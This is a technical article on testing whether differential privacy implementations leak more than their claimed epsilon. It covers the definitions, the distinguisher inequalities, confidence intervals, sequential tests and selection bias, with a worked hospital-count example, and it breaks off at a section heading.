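# Testing Whether a Differential Privacy Implementation Exceeds Its Claimed Epsilon

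## What a claimed epsilon promises and how an experiment can refute it

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics, trained models and other results drawn from personal data while limiting what they reveal about any one person. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. A program that satisfies it adds random noise during its computation, and its makers state the strength of the protection as a number, epsilon (ε). The smaller epsilon is, the less the output can depend on any one person's data. The US Census Bureau, Google, Apple and the Wikimedia Foundation have used differential privacy, and *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) describes 21 deployments in a common format.

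The proof behind a claimed epsilon covers an algorithm on paper, and the code that runs may differ from that algorithm. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual causes: wrong estimates of how much one person's data can change the result, processing steps that depend on the data when they should not, errors in tracking privacy loss across several queries, weak random numbers, and rounding in computer arithmetic. Its audit of 12 open-source libraries found 13 violations. Users are unlikely to notice such a fault, because a count with too little noise looks the same as one with enough.

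An audit tests a claimed epsilon by running the program on two inputs that differ in one person's data and measuring how easily the outputs can be told apart. If they are easier to tell apart than the claimed epsilon permits, the claim is false. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of research back to 2013.

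### The definition

Call the randomised algorithm under test the mechanism, M. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbouring datasets if they differ in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In words, one person's data can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely as it would otherwise be, plus a small additive allowance, delta (δ). The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when epsilon is 0.1, about 2.7 when epsilon is 1, and nearly 3,000 when epsilon is 8. Because D and D′ can swap places, the same limit applies to making an outcome less likely.

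A survey technique from 1965 illustrates the definition. Each respondent flips a coin before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question. If it lands heads, the respondent tells the truth; if it lands tails, a second coin flip decides the answer. The respondent therefore gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4, so a "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. Epsilon is then the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 (Cyffers, 2025, *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*).

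The probabilities in the definition come only from the mechanism's own randomness, so the guarantee does not depend on where the data came from or what an observer already knows. It also does not prevent an observer from learning things about people. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper, give the example of Alice, whom the observer knows to be a smoker. A private study finds that smoking goes with lung disease, and the observer concludes that Alice is at high risk. The observer would have reached that conclusion whether or not Alice took part, so the study has not broken its guarantee. Because a correct guess about someone is not by itself evidence of a violation, an audit has to compare runs with a person's data to runs without it.

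The usual advice is that delta should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset. Dwork and colleagues describe a mechanism that publishes each record in the clear with some small probability p. If delta is zero, this mechanism doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any finite epsilon, because an output containing Alice's record has probability p if Alice is in the data and probability zero if she is not. But it does satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = p. In a dataset of a million people, a delta of one in a million would therefore permit a mechanism that publishes one person's record per run on average.

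### Neighbours, sensitivity and noise

"Differ in one person's data" has two common readings. Under the add/remove relation, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. Under the replace-one relation, the datasets are the same size but one record has different contents. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a mechanism with a given epsilon under add/remove has at most twice that epsilon under replace-one. Annamalai and colleagues also describe a compromise called zero-out, where a blank record replaces a real one.

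The amount of noise a mechanism needs depends on the sensitivity of the quantity it publishes, which is the largest change one person's data can make to that quantity before noise is added. A count of people has sensitivity 1. A histogram also has sensitivity 1 under add/remove, because adding or removing a person changes exactly one bar by one. Under replace-one, the histogram's sensitivity is 2, because one bar can fall by one while another rises by one.

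The Laplace mechanism adds noise whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, in proportion to exp(−|y|/b), where b is the scale. Suppose the true values on two neighbouring datasets are f(D) and f(D′). At any output t, the ratio of the two densities is

exp((|t − f(D′)| − |t − f(D)|)/b) ≤ exp(|f(D) − f(D′)|/b) ≤ exp(sensitivity/b).

The mechanism therefore satisfies pure differential privacy (δ = 0) at ε = sensitivity/b. A programmer who wants a given ε sets b to sensitivity/ε. This argument holds only if the programmer has the correct sensitivity.

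The Gaussian mechanism instead adds normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation σ that depends on the L2 sensitivity, the largest Euclidean distance that one person's data can move the true value. The Laplace mechanism uses the L1 sensitivity, which sums the absolute changes in each coordinate. If one person moves a true value from 0 to Δ, the ratio of the densities at output t is exp(Δ(2t − Δ)/(2σ²)). This ratio grows without limit as t increases, so the Gaussian mechanism has no finite epsilon at δ = 0, and a positive delta is needed to cover the far tail. For epsilon below 1, the textbook setting is σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which gives a standard deviation of about 9.7 for a count at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. The guarantee can also be expressed as mu-GDP, which means that telling from the output whether one person's data was changed is at least as hard as telling apart two normal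 distributions with standard deviation 1 and means mu apart.

Real programs chain many such steps together, and two properties let their developers reason about the whole. Under the first, composition, the epsilons of the steps add up, and so do the deltas. If two hospitals each publish results at epsilon 1, a patient of both has a guarantee of epsilon 2 for the two releases together. Simple addition is pessimistic for long sequences. A hundred queries at epsilon 0.1 add up to 10, but a sharper bound from 2010 gives about 6.3 if delta increases by one millionth. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath later worked out the exact worst case in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013).

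The other property, post-processing, is that anything computed from the output without going back to the data has the same guarantee as the output itself. This holds because, for any function g and any set T, g(output) lands in T exactly when the output lands in the set of values that g maps into T, and the definition already covers every set of outputs.

### The inequality behind every audit

A distinguisher is a rule that looks at an output and guesses which of two neighbouring datasets produced it. Let D₁ contain the person's data and D₀ lack it, and let S be the set of outputs on which the distinguisher guesses "present". Its true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that M(D₁) falls in S. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that M(D₀) falls in S. Putting both into the definition gives

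TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Nothing here depends on how the distinguisher works. It could be a threshold, a neural network or a person squinting at a chart. It may even flip coins of its own, since its guess is only post-processing of the output. Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A statistical framework for differential privacy*, proved the case δ = 0 in the language of hypothesis tests: a test that wrongly rejects with probability γ can rightly reject with probability at most γe^ε. Exchanging the two datasets gives a companion inequality for guesses of "absent":

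1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ.

Together they limit how well any attacker can detect a person's presence. If delta is zero, an attacker who tolerates a 5% false alarm rate can detect a person who is present at most 5.5% of the time when epsilon is 0.1, and at most 13.6% when it is 1. At epsilon 4 the limit is 98%, which barely constrains the attacker. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), written about the 2020 US census, tabulates these maxima for a range of epsilons and false alarm rates.

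For an auditor the useful step is to turn the inequality round. If some distinguisher has known error rates, then, as long as its TPR exceeds delta,

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

An experiment gives a lower bound on the true epsilon, while a proof gives an upper bound. The definition of differential privacy applies to every pair of neighboring datasets and every set of outputs. A proof has to cover all of them, and its bound may be larger than necessary if the argument is loose. An experiment tests one pair and one set, so it might show that epsilon is at least 2 when an untested pair would show that it is at least 5.

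If the proof, the code and the audit are all correct, the true epsilon lies between the experiment's lower bound and the proof's upper bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one of the three is wrong, but the contradiction alone does not show which. The proof may contain a mistake, or the code may not do what the proof assumes. The audit can also be wrong because it estimates its error rates from a finite number of runs, so auditors put a confidence interval around those rates before reporting a violation.

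*Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) audited Backpropagation Clipping, a method for training models privately, whose official implementation had a claimed epsilon of 0.21. The audit trained 100,000 models on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and another 100,000 on a neighbouring dataset. The two groups' outputs were far easier to tell apart than that epsilon allows. If the claim were true, the probability of such a result would be far below one in ten billion. A thousand models would have been enough to reject the claim at 99% confidence.

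Kairouz and colleagues also proved the converse: if both inequalities hold for every neighbouring pair and every set S, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private. So whenever a mechanism violates its claim, some distinguisher performs better than the claim allows, but an audit may not find it. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) includes experiments on models trained with less noise than their claimed epsilon required. An audit that tested the (ε, δ) inequality directly did not detect the violation, even where the proper bound on epsilon was 2.17, which exceeded the claim. An audit that fails to refute a claim gives assurance only if it is tight, meaning that its bound comes close to the true epsilon. Annamalai and colleagues omit this condition when they write that programmers and clients can take assurance from such an audit, though they make much the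 same point when they discuss loose audits.

### A count that leaks twice its claim

Suppose a program counts the rows that match some condition in a table of hospital visits, and adds Laplace noise of scale 1. A patient can have two visits in the table, but the program's documentation claims epsilon 1 for each patient on the grounds that a count has sensitivity 1.

One dataset has no matching rows, and its neighbour has one extra patient with two matching rows, so the true counts are 0 and 2. The distinguisher guesses "present" whenever the output is at least 2. If the patient is absent, the noise alone must reach 2, which has probability ½e^(−2), or 0.068. If the patient is present, the noise only has to be non-negative, which has probability 0.5. An epsilon of 1 would limit the true positive rate to 2.718 × 0.068, or 0.184, but the actual rate is 0.5. This is e² times the false positive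 rate, so the true epsilon is at least 2.

The true epsilon is also at most 2, because the Laplace proof bounds it by the correct sensitivity, 2, divided by the scale, 1. The lower and upper bounds are equal, so the true epsilon is exactly 2. Dwork and colleagues give the general rule, called group privacy, that a guarantee of epsilon for one row becomes a guarantee of k times epsilon for k rows.

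The choice of threshold matters, as the same example shows. The last two columns give the lower bound on epsilon from each inequality.

| Guess "present" if output is at least | FPR | TPR | Bound from "present" guesses | Bound from "absent" guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.62 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 0.068 | 0.500 | 2.00 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.184 | 2.00 | 0.18 |

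A threshold of 1 gives the most accurate distinguisher, which is right about 82% of the time, but it never reaches the full epsilon of 2. A threshold of 3 does reach it, but relies on an event so rare that an auditor would need many more runs to measure it.

### What a claim must specify

The violation above occurs because the claim is per patient. If the documentation had claimed epsilon 1 per visit, neighbouring datasets would differ in one row, the counts to compare would be 0 and 1, and the true epsilon would be 1, as claimed. An auditor who mistakes a per-visit claim for a per-patient one will report a violation in a correct program, and one who makes the opposite mistake will pass a faulty program.

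A claim is testable only if it fixes five things: epsilon, delta, the neighbour relation, the unit it protects, and the outputs it covers. The unit may be a person or a record, and Nanayakkara and colleagues also mention households, single events, and everything one user does in a day. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines lists real deployments on his blog, "Ted is writing things", and two of them show why the unit matters. One release uses an epsilon of 0.44 for each metric, with at most six metrics per user per day, for a total of 2.64 with the user-day as the unit. Google's Environmental Insights Explorer, which reports on how people travel, has an epsilon of 2 with the user-week as the unit. Adding the first release's daily epsilon over seven days gives 18.48, compared with Google's 2 for the same period.

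An epsilon claimed for Gaussian noise is nearly meaningless without a delta, because the same noise satisfies a different epsilon for each delta. The claim also needs to list the outputs it covers, because organisations sometimes publish exact figures alongside noisy ones. For example, a release might contain a noisy breakdown of a population and its exact total. Under add/remove, neighbouring datasets have different totals, so the exact total always reveals which one was used, and no finite epsilon holds. Under replace-one, both datasets have the same total, so publishing it does no harm. Repeated releases from the same data should also be listed, since their epsilons add up.

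Published claims often omit some of this information. The registry format that Nanayakkara and colleagues propose has three tiers of disclosure. The top two include epsilon, delta and the protected unit, but only the top tier includes a precise definition of neighbouring datasets, the quantities released without protection, and the accounting across queries. An auditor would usually need a top-tier entry. The format draws on *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in final form in March 2025.

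### The audit as a game

Annamalai and colleagues describe the audit as a game between an adversary, who is the auditor, and a challenger. The auditor first picks a base dataset and a way of drawing canaries, which are records designed to have a detectable influence on the output. The challenger then runs the mechanism repeatedly with randomly drawn canaries. In the simplest version, a coin flip before each run decides whether a single canary is included. The auditor receives the outputs but not the coin flips, and applies the distinguisher to each output to guess whether the canary was included. For a simple count, the distinguisher can be a threshold. For a trained model, it is usually a membership inference attack, which guesses from the model whether a given record was in its training data. Finally, the auditor compares the guesses with the coin flips to reach a verdict on the claim or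 estimate epsilon.

In the hospital example the base dataset has no matching rows, and the canary is a patient with two.

This auditor has powers that few real attackers have, such as choosing everybody else's data. Those powers are fair for checking a claimed epsilon, because the definition of differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, however contrived. They are less obviously fair for estimating how much a system leaks in practice, which Annamalai and colleagues treat as a separate goal, for which weaker and more realistic adversaries make sense.

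Auditors also differ in how much of the mechanism they can see. A black-box auditor sees only the final outputs. This approach catches faults whatever their cause and needs no changes to the program, but a long pipeline can take a prohibitive number of runs to test, and a failed test doesn't show where the fault is. Some researchers use "black-box" to mean the ability to query a model, while others use it to mean access to a fixed batch of synthetic records. A white-box auditor sees every internal state. The distinction matters for DP-SGD, the standard way to train models privately, because its usual proof assumes an observer who sees the model after every step, while most developers release only the final model. A black-box bound well below the claimed epsilon may therefore mean only that the final model reveals less than the full sequence would.

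Cebere and colleagues work in between, with grey-box access. Their auditor sees the calls that a program makes to its noise-adding components, including the input values and the sensitivity that the programmer declared, but doesn't need to see the components' inner code. Formal verification, which proves privacy from the source code, would give more certainty, but it usually requires rewriting the program in a specialised language. In the hospital example, a grey-box auditor would run the program once without the extra patient and once with. The Laplace component would receive 0 in the first run and 2 in the second. This difference exceeds the declared sensitivity of 1, so two runs would reveal the fault without any statistics.

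## Turning repeated runs into a lower bound on epsilon

With few runs, luck can make a distinguisher look better than it is. For example, it might make no false positives in 20 runs, and dividing by that observed rate of zero would give an infinite epsilon even for a correct program. The auditor therefore replaces each observed rate with the least favourable rate that could plausibly have produced the data.

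### From counts to a bound

Before the first run, the auditor fixes the pair of datasets, the distinguisher, the number of runs n and a confidence level, usually 95%. Finding a revealing pair of datasets is a separate problem.

1. Run the mechanism n times on each dataset. Count the false positives, x, among the runs without the person's data and the true positives, y, among the runs with it.
2. Split the allowed error. At 95% confidence the bound may be too high 5% of the time, so each of the two rates gets 2.5%. The chance that at least one of the two estimates fails is at most the sum, 5%.
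3. Compute an upper bound on the false positive rate, FPR⁺, and a lower bound on the true positive rate, TPR⁻.
4. Insert both in the inequality and take the logarithm: ε ≥ ln((TPR⁻ − δ)/FPR⁺).

Step 3 usually relies on the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Each run is a yes-or-no trial with a fixed probability, so the counts follow a binomial distribution. FPR⁺ is the rate at which a count of x or fewer would have a probability of exactly 2.5%, and any higher rate would make a count that low even less likely. FPR⁺ equals the 97.5% quantile of the Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution, and TPR⁻ equals the 2.5% quantile of the Beta(y, n − y + 1) distribution. The method uses the exact binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation, so it remains valid when the counts are tiny, as they often are in audits.

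The inequality for "absent" guesses requires no further estimates, because an upper bound on the false positive rate gives a lower bound on the true negative rate. The auditor can compute ln((1 − FPR⁺ − δ)/(1 − TPR⁻)) from the same two numbers and keep the larger of the two lower bounds on epsilon.

Take the hospital example, with its claimed epsilon of 1, its true epsilon of 2 and a threshold of 2. If the counts come out at their expected values, the bounds are these:

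| Runs per dataset | False positives | True positives | FPR⁺ | TPR⁻ | Lower bound on epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 50 | 0.139 | 0.398 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 500 | 0.085 | 0.469 | 1.70 |
| 10,000 | 677 | 5,000 | 0.073 | 0.490 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 67,668 | 500,000 | 0.068 | 0.499 | 1.99 |

The audit barely refutes the claim with 100 runs but clearly refutes it with 10,000. With 100 runs, one more false positive would reduce the lower bound on epsilon to 0.97, and the auditor would miss a program that leaks twice what it should.

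### The ceiling set by the number of runs

If the distinguisher makes no mistakes in n runs, the auditor can conclude only that the false positive rate is small, not that it is zero. Its upper bound, FPR⁺, is the rate p that satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so p is about ln(40)/n, or 3.7/n. By the same argument, the true positive rate is at least 1 − 3.7/n, which gives a lower bound on epsilon of about ln(n/3.7).

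The ceiling on the lower bound is 3.3 for 100 runs per dataset, 5.6 for 1,000 and 7.9 for 10,000. With 1,000 runs, any program whose outputs the distinguisher classifies perfectly gets a bound of 5.6, even one that prints its input and so provides no privacy. Each additional unit of epsilon takes 2.7 times as many runs, so an auditor trying to refute a claim of 8 needs at least 11,000 runs on each dataset. Raising the confidence level has a comparatively small effect. Annamalai and colleagues suggest 99.999% for critical applications, which lowers the ceiling for 1,000 runs from 5.6 to about 4.4.

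The ceiling depends slightly on the choice of interval. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, calculate it for a flawless attack over 2,000 trials in total, at a nominal 90% confidence. They get 5.6 with two-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals, 5.81 with one-sided ones, and 6.25 with one-sided Jeffreys intervals, which come from Bayesian statistics.

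### What delta does to the bound

In the formula, delta only reduces the true positive rate. If TPR⁻ is 0.398 and delta is 0.00001, the bound changes in the fifth decimal place. Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022) set delta to zero in *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*. They say the smallest probability they can measure with confidence is around 0.01, far above any sensible delta.

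With Gaussian noise, however, delta can leave the bound far below the true epsilon. A count with sensitivity 1 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 has a true epsilon of 4.38 at a delta of 0.00001. If the true counts are 0 and 1, the inequality reaches that value only for outputs above 4.88, where the false positive rate is about one in two million and the true positive rate about one in 19,000. With 1,000 runs per dataset, the auditor would almost certainly see no outputs in that region. A threshold low enough to produce usable counts gives a bound of about 1.4 at best, even though the code, the distinguisher and the statistics are all correct.

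### Trade-off curves and mu-GDP

The remedy is to use more information about how the two error rates are related. Here α is the false positive rate and β is the false negative rate, 1 − TPR. For a mechanism and a pair of neighbouring datasets, the trade-off curve gives the smallest β that any distinguisher can achieve at each α. No distinguisher does much better than guessing if the curve is near the line β = 1 − α, while a curve close to the axes means that some distinguisher is nearly always right.

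In f-DP, a privacy claim is a curve f that the mechanism's trade-off curve must never fall below, whichever neighbouring datasets the auditor picks. An (ε, δ) claim corresponds to the piecewise linear curve max(0, 1 − δ − e^ε α, e^(−ε)(1 − δ − α)). Gaussian noise produces a smooth curve that touches the piecewise linear curve for a given ε and δ at only two points, one for each type of guess. This is why the auditor of the noisy count had to look so far into the tail.

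Under mu-GDP, the curve is that of telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. The best distinguisher for that task is a threshold t. Its false positive rate is α = 1 − Φ(t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and its false negative rate is β = Φ(t − μ). Solving both equations for t and subtracting gives μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β). Any distinguisher that does this well against a mechanism therefore proves that

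μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β).

The auditor inserts the Clopper-Pearson upper bounds for α and β. To convert the result to epsilon, the auditor picks a delta and solves

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For the noisy count, each type of error occurs 31% of the time with a threshold halfway between the true values. With 1,000 runs per dataset, the upper bounds on both error rates are about 0.339, so μ is at least 0.83. At a delta of 0.00001, this converts to an epsilon of about 3.5, compared with 1.4 from the direct method and a true value of 4.38. The auditor measures the middle of the curve, where errors are common, and uses the curve's known shape to infer the tail.

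That inference is valid only if the curve's shape is known. Using the bound on μ to test a mu-GDP claim requires no such assumption, because a pair of error rates below the claimed curve refutes the claim whatever the true curve looks like. Converting the bound to epsilon does require it, as the hospital count with Laplace noise shows. At a threshold of 1, both error rates are 0.184, so μ is at least 1.80. Treating the curve as Gaussian would convert this to an epsilon of about 8.8 at a delta of 0.00001, more than four times the true value of 2.

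The Gaussian curve is exact for Gaussian noise added to a quantity of fixed sensitivity, and for a sequence of such steps. It is an approximation for DP-SGD, which trains each step on a random sample of the data. Annamalai and colleagues report that audits of DP-SGD became much tighter once auditors tested trade-off curves, but that the exact curve is unknown for many common ways of sampling the data. Assuming the designed curve is also somewhat circular when the code may be wrong, because a bug may change the shape of the noise as well as its amount. A point below the designed curve still shows that the program departs from its design, but it doesn't by itself establish that the stated epsilon fails at the stated delta.

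### Narrower intervals from the same runs

Clopper-Pearson bounds are safe but wasteful when an auditor combines two of them. The calculation assumes bad luck in both counts at once, which is much rarer than bad luck in either. Lu and colleagues estimate that the real error is of the order of the square of the nominal one, or about 0.25% instead of 5%. They use the Katz interval, which bounds the ratio of the two rates directly. For x false positives and y true positives in n runs each, its lower end at 95% is

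ln(y/x) − 1.96 √(1/y + 1/x − 2/n).

For the hospital example with 100 runs, this gives a lower bound of 1.23, compared with 1.05 from the separate bounds. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, the interval's actual coverage was close to the nominal 95%. However, it relies on a normal approximation and is undefined when there are no false positives. The largest lower bound it can give is about ln(n) − 1.96, or 4.9 for 1,000 runs, so Clopper-Pearson works better for a near-perfect attack.

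Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues achieve the same saving with a Bayesian method. They give each error rate a prior distribution that favours no particular value (the Jeffreys prior) and update it with the observed counts. For each pair of possible error rates, there is a smallest epsilon that allows it. The total probability of the pairs that a given epsilon allows is therefore the probability that the mechanism's epsilon, as far as this attack can reveal it, is no larger than that value. Repeating this calculation across values of epsilon gives a distribution, from which the auditor reads a credible interval.

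Their worked example has 200 runs, with 25 false positives and 35 false negatives out of 100 each. Separate intervals for the two rates give a 90% interval for epsilon of 0.295 to 1.489, while the Bayesian interval is 0.522 to 1.268. In a simulation of an attack with 60% accuracy, estimating epsilon to within 0.15 took about 1,500 samples with Clopper-Pearson and just over 500 with the Bayesian method. In experiments on image and text classifiers, the Bayesian intervals were 34% to 40% narrower. For a text model trained with a claimed epsilon of 4, the Clopper-Pearson interval ran from zero to infinity and the Bayesian interval from 0.22 to 7.0.

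A credible interval depends on its prior and does not guarantee that a correct program will fail the audit at most 5% of the time, whatever the true error rates are. An auditor who intends to report a violation may want that guarantee. The upper end of the interval describes only what this particular attack can detect.

### Tests that may stop early

So far the auditor has had to choose n in advance, but the right choice depends on the size of the violation, which the audit is meant to discover. Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy*, say that audits commonly use 100 to 1,000 times as many samples as necessary, to be safe.

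Repeating an ordinary test after every run and stopping as soon as it rejects the claim raises the chance of rejecting a true claim. Kutta and colleagues simulated data for which the hypothesis was true and applied a t-test with a 5% error rate after each new observation. After 200 observations, about 24% of their 1,000 simulations had rejected the hypothesis at least once. This figure tends to 100% as the number of observations grows without limit.

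González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, built a test that allows the auditor to look after every run. It works like a gambler who bets against the claim, starting with one unit of money. In each round the auditor draws one output from each dataset, X and Y, and compares their scores under a function f that the test keeps improving as outputs arrive. If the claim holds, the expected difference f(X) − f(Y) cannot exceed a limit τ, which depends on epsilon and delta. The auditor multiplies the gambler's money by

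1 + λ(f(X) − f(Y) − τ),

where the stake λ is chosen before the outputs are drawn. When the claim is true, the money does not grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that it ever reaches 20 units to one in 20. The auditor can stop and reject the claim at that moment, with 95% confidence, however many times they have looked.

González and colleagues tried the test on four faulty programs for publishing a noisy mean, all of which used the exact number of records where they should not have. At a claimed epsilon of 0.01, the test detected three of the faults in all 20 trials, after an average of 192 to 331 observations. It detected the fourth in 85% of trials, after about 1,140 observations. An earlier test with a fixed sample size had missed two of the four faults with 500,000 observations. The new test did not flag either of two correct programs in any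 trial.

Running the test for many candidate epsilons in parallel also gives a lower bound, which is the smallest candidate that the test has not rejected. But the method is weak for epsilons above about 0.6. The difference in scores can never average more than 1.41, and the limit τ rises from 0.07 at an epsilon of 0.1 to 1.28 at an epsilon of 3, which leaves little room to detect a violation. For a training run without any effective privacy, the lower bound was only 0.59 after 2,500 observations.

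Kutta and colleagues instead test a whole trade-off curve sequentially. On the same noisy-mean programs, their test needed roughly 10% to 25% as many samples at small epsilons as González and colleagues reported, and it detected the faults over a wider range of larger epsilons. They caution that the two methods test different kinds of claim, so the comparison may not hold for other mechanisms.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

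A distinguisher usually gives each output a score and guesses "present" when the score is above some threshold. Every method described above for a fixed number of runs assumes that the auditor chose the threshold without looking at the scores used to compute the final bound. An auditor who instead computes the bound at every threshold and reports the largest is more likely to report one that is too high, because each bound has some chance of being too high and the largest is too high whenever any of them is.

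Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found this practice in many published audits. It may partly rest on an argument from *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that the choice of threshold is harmless because, with exact error rates, every threshold on a Gaussian trade-off curve implies the same μ. But error rates estimated from a finite number of runs vary by chance, and taking the maximum favors thresholds where chance has raised the estimate of μ.

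To measure the effect, Dorseuil and colleagues simulated a mechanism with a known answer. They drew n scores from a normal distribution with mean 0, for the runs without the canary, and n from one with mean μ, for the runs with it. A threshold on these scores is the best possible attack, so the true parameter is exactly μ. They carried out 10,000 audits for each combination of μ and n, and counted how often the reported lower bound exceeded the truth. At 95% confidence this should happen at most 5% of the time. When they reported the best threshold without correction, the rates were:

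| True μ | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 8.2% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 9.0% | 16.4% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 8.9% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 3.4% | 15.3% |

More runs make the problem worse, probably because they offer more distinct thresholds to choose from. With few runs, two separate Clopper-Pearson bounds are conservative enough to hide the bias. At a fixed threshold, the bound was too high in at most 0.3% of audits, close to what Lu and colleagues' estimate predicts. The problem persists at 99% confidence, where the uncorrected method with 10,000 runs failed up to 3.0% of the time, above the 1% limit.

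Dorseuil and colleagues compare five valid alternatives. The simplest is to fix the threshold, or its target false positive rate, before the audit. This carries no statistical penalty, but a choice made without seeing the results may be one at which the attack is weak.

Another way to avoid this bias is to choose the threshold using some of the runs and compute the bound from the rest. *Debugging Differential Privacy* did this, so the bias does not affect its refutation of Backpropagation Clipping. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) does the same in an audit of a synthetic-data method, with a million trials per dataset. It also tests five canaries and reports the best, so it allows each canary only a fifth of the 5% error.

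The Bonferroni correction works on the same principle as that division by five. The auditor lists m thresholds in advance and divides the allowed error by m. All m bounds then hold at once, so the auditor may report the largest. In the hospital example with 100 runs, correcting for four candidate thresholds would lower the bound at the threshold of 2 from 1.05 to about 0.84, and the auditor would miss the violation.

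The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers every possible threshold at once, so there is no need to list candidates. It adds the same margin, √(ln(2/γ)/(2n)), to each observed error rate, where γ is the total allowed probability of error. For 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043, which is small compared with an error rate of 30% but far larger than one of 0.1%. Under the direct formula with delta near zero, an attack with no observed errors would give a lower bound on epsilon of only 3.1, instead of 5.6. The inequality also requires independent scores, so it can't be used for audits that draw many scores from one training run.

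In the K-fold method, the auditor splits the scores into K parts, uses one part to choose a threshold, and uses the others to compute a lower bound on epsilon. Repeating this for each part gives K bounds. The auditor may report the largest if each bound is computed with only 1/K of the allowed error probability.

Dorseuil and colleagues then re-ran six earlier audits of private training and changed only how the bound was calculated. In five of the six, the original auditors had picked the best threshold, or the best number of guesses, on the same scores they used to compute the bound. The table gives averages over 16 repetitions for the smallest and largest claimed epsilon in each of those five audits.

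| Audit | Claimed epsilon | Uncorrected bound | Best valid bound | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, from *Tight Auditing* | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −93% |
| | 16 | 14.08 | 11.95 | −15% |
| Single run, (ε, δ) claim | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −34% |
| | 8 | 3.57 | 3.09 | −13% |
| Single run, trade-off curve | 1 | 0.70 | 0.47 | −33% |
| | 8 | 5.18 | 4.39 | −15% |
| Final model only, inserted record | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 | −74% |
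| | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 | −12% |
| Final model only, inserted gradients | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 | −32% |
| | 24 | 20.02 | 18.94 | −5% |

The sixth audit had used held-out data and was already valid. There, the K-fold method raised the bounds by 16% to 40%.

Dorseuil and colleagues write in their abstract that uncorrected earlier audits violate the theoretical upper bounds up to four times more often than their confidence level implies. This claim comes from the simulation, where the failure rate was 19.4% against a permitted 5%. They did not measure failure rates on the trained models, where the true epsilon is unknown. Bias explains only part of the drop of 5% to 93%. The valid methods also give bounds that are lower than necessary. In the simulation, their bounds exceeded the true epsilon in fewer than 0.5% of audits, when 5% would have been acceptable. The best bound the data could support at 95%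 confidence probably lies between the two columns.

The correction matters most for claims of tightness. In the white-box audit, the uncorrected bounds reached 78% to 88% of the claimed epsilon when that epsilon was 4 or more, which suggests that the theoretical bound is nearly tight. The valid bounds reached only 46% to 75%. For an auditor checking a program against its claim, the greater danger is wrongly reporting a violation, which the uncorrected method could do for up to one in five correct programs. Dorseuil and colleagues recommend K-fold as a default because it came first or second in every re-analysis. They add that the auditor must choose a method before seeing the scores, because reporting the best of several valid bounds would reintroduce the selection bias.

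## Crafting neighbouring datasets and choosing the output to test

An audit's lower bound comes from one pair of neighbouring datasets and one output event, the set of outputs that the distinguisher classifies as "present". If the pair does not trigger the fault, or the event concerns the wrong part of the output, more runs only bring the estimate closer to a value that is too low. In the hospital example, the audit reached the true epsilon of 2 because the added patient had two matching rows. With a one-row patient, the bound would have been at most 1 and the audit would have missed the fault.

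### How the pair and the event limit the bound

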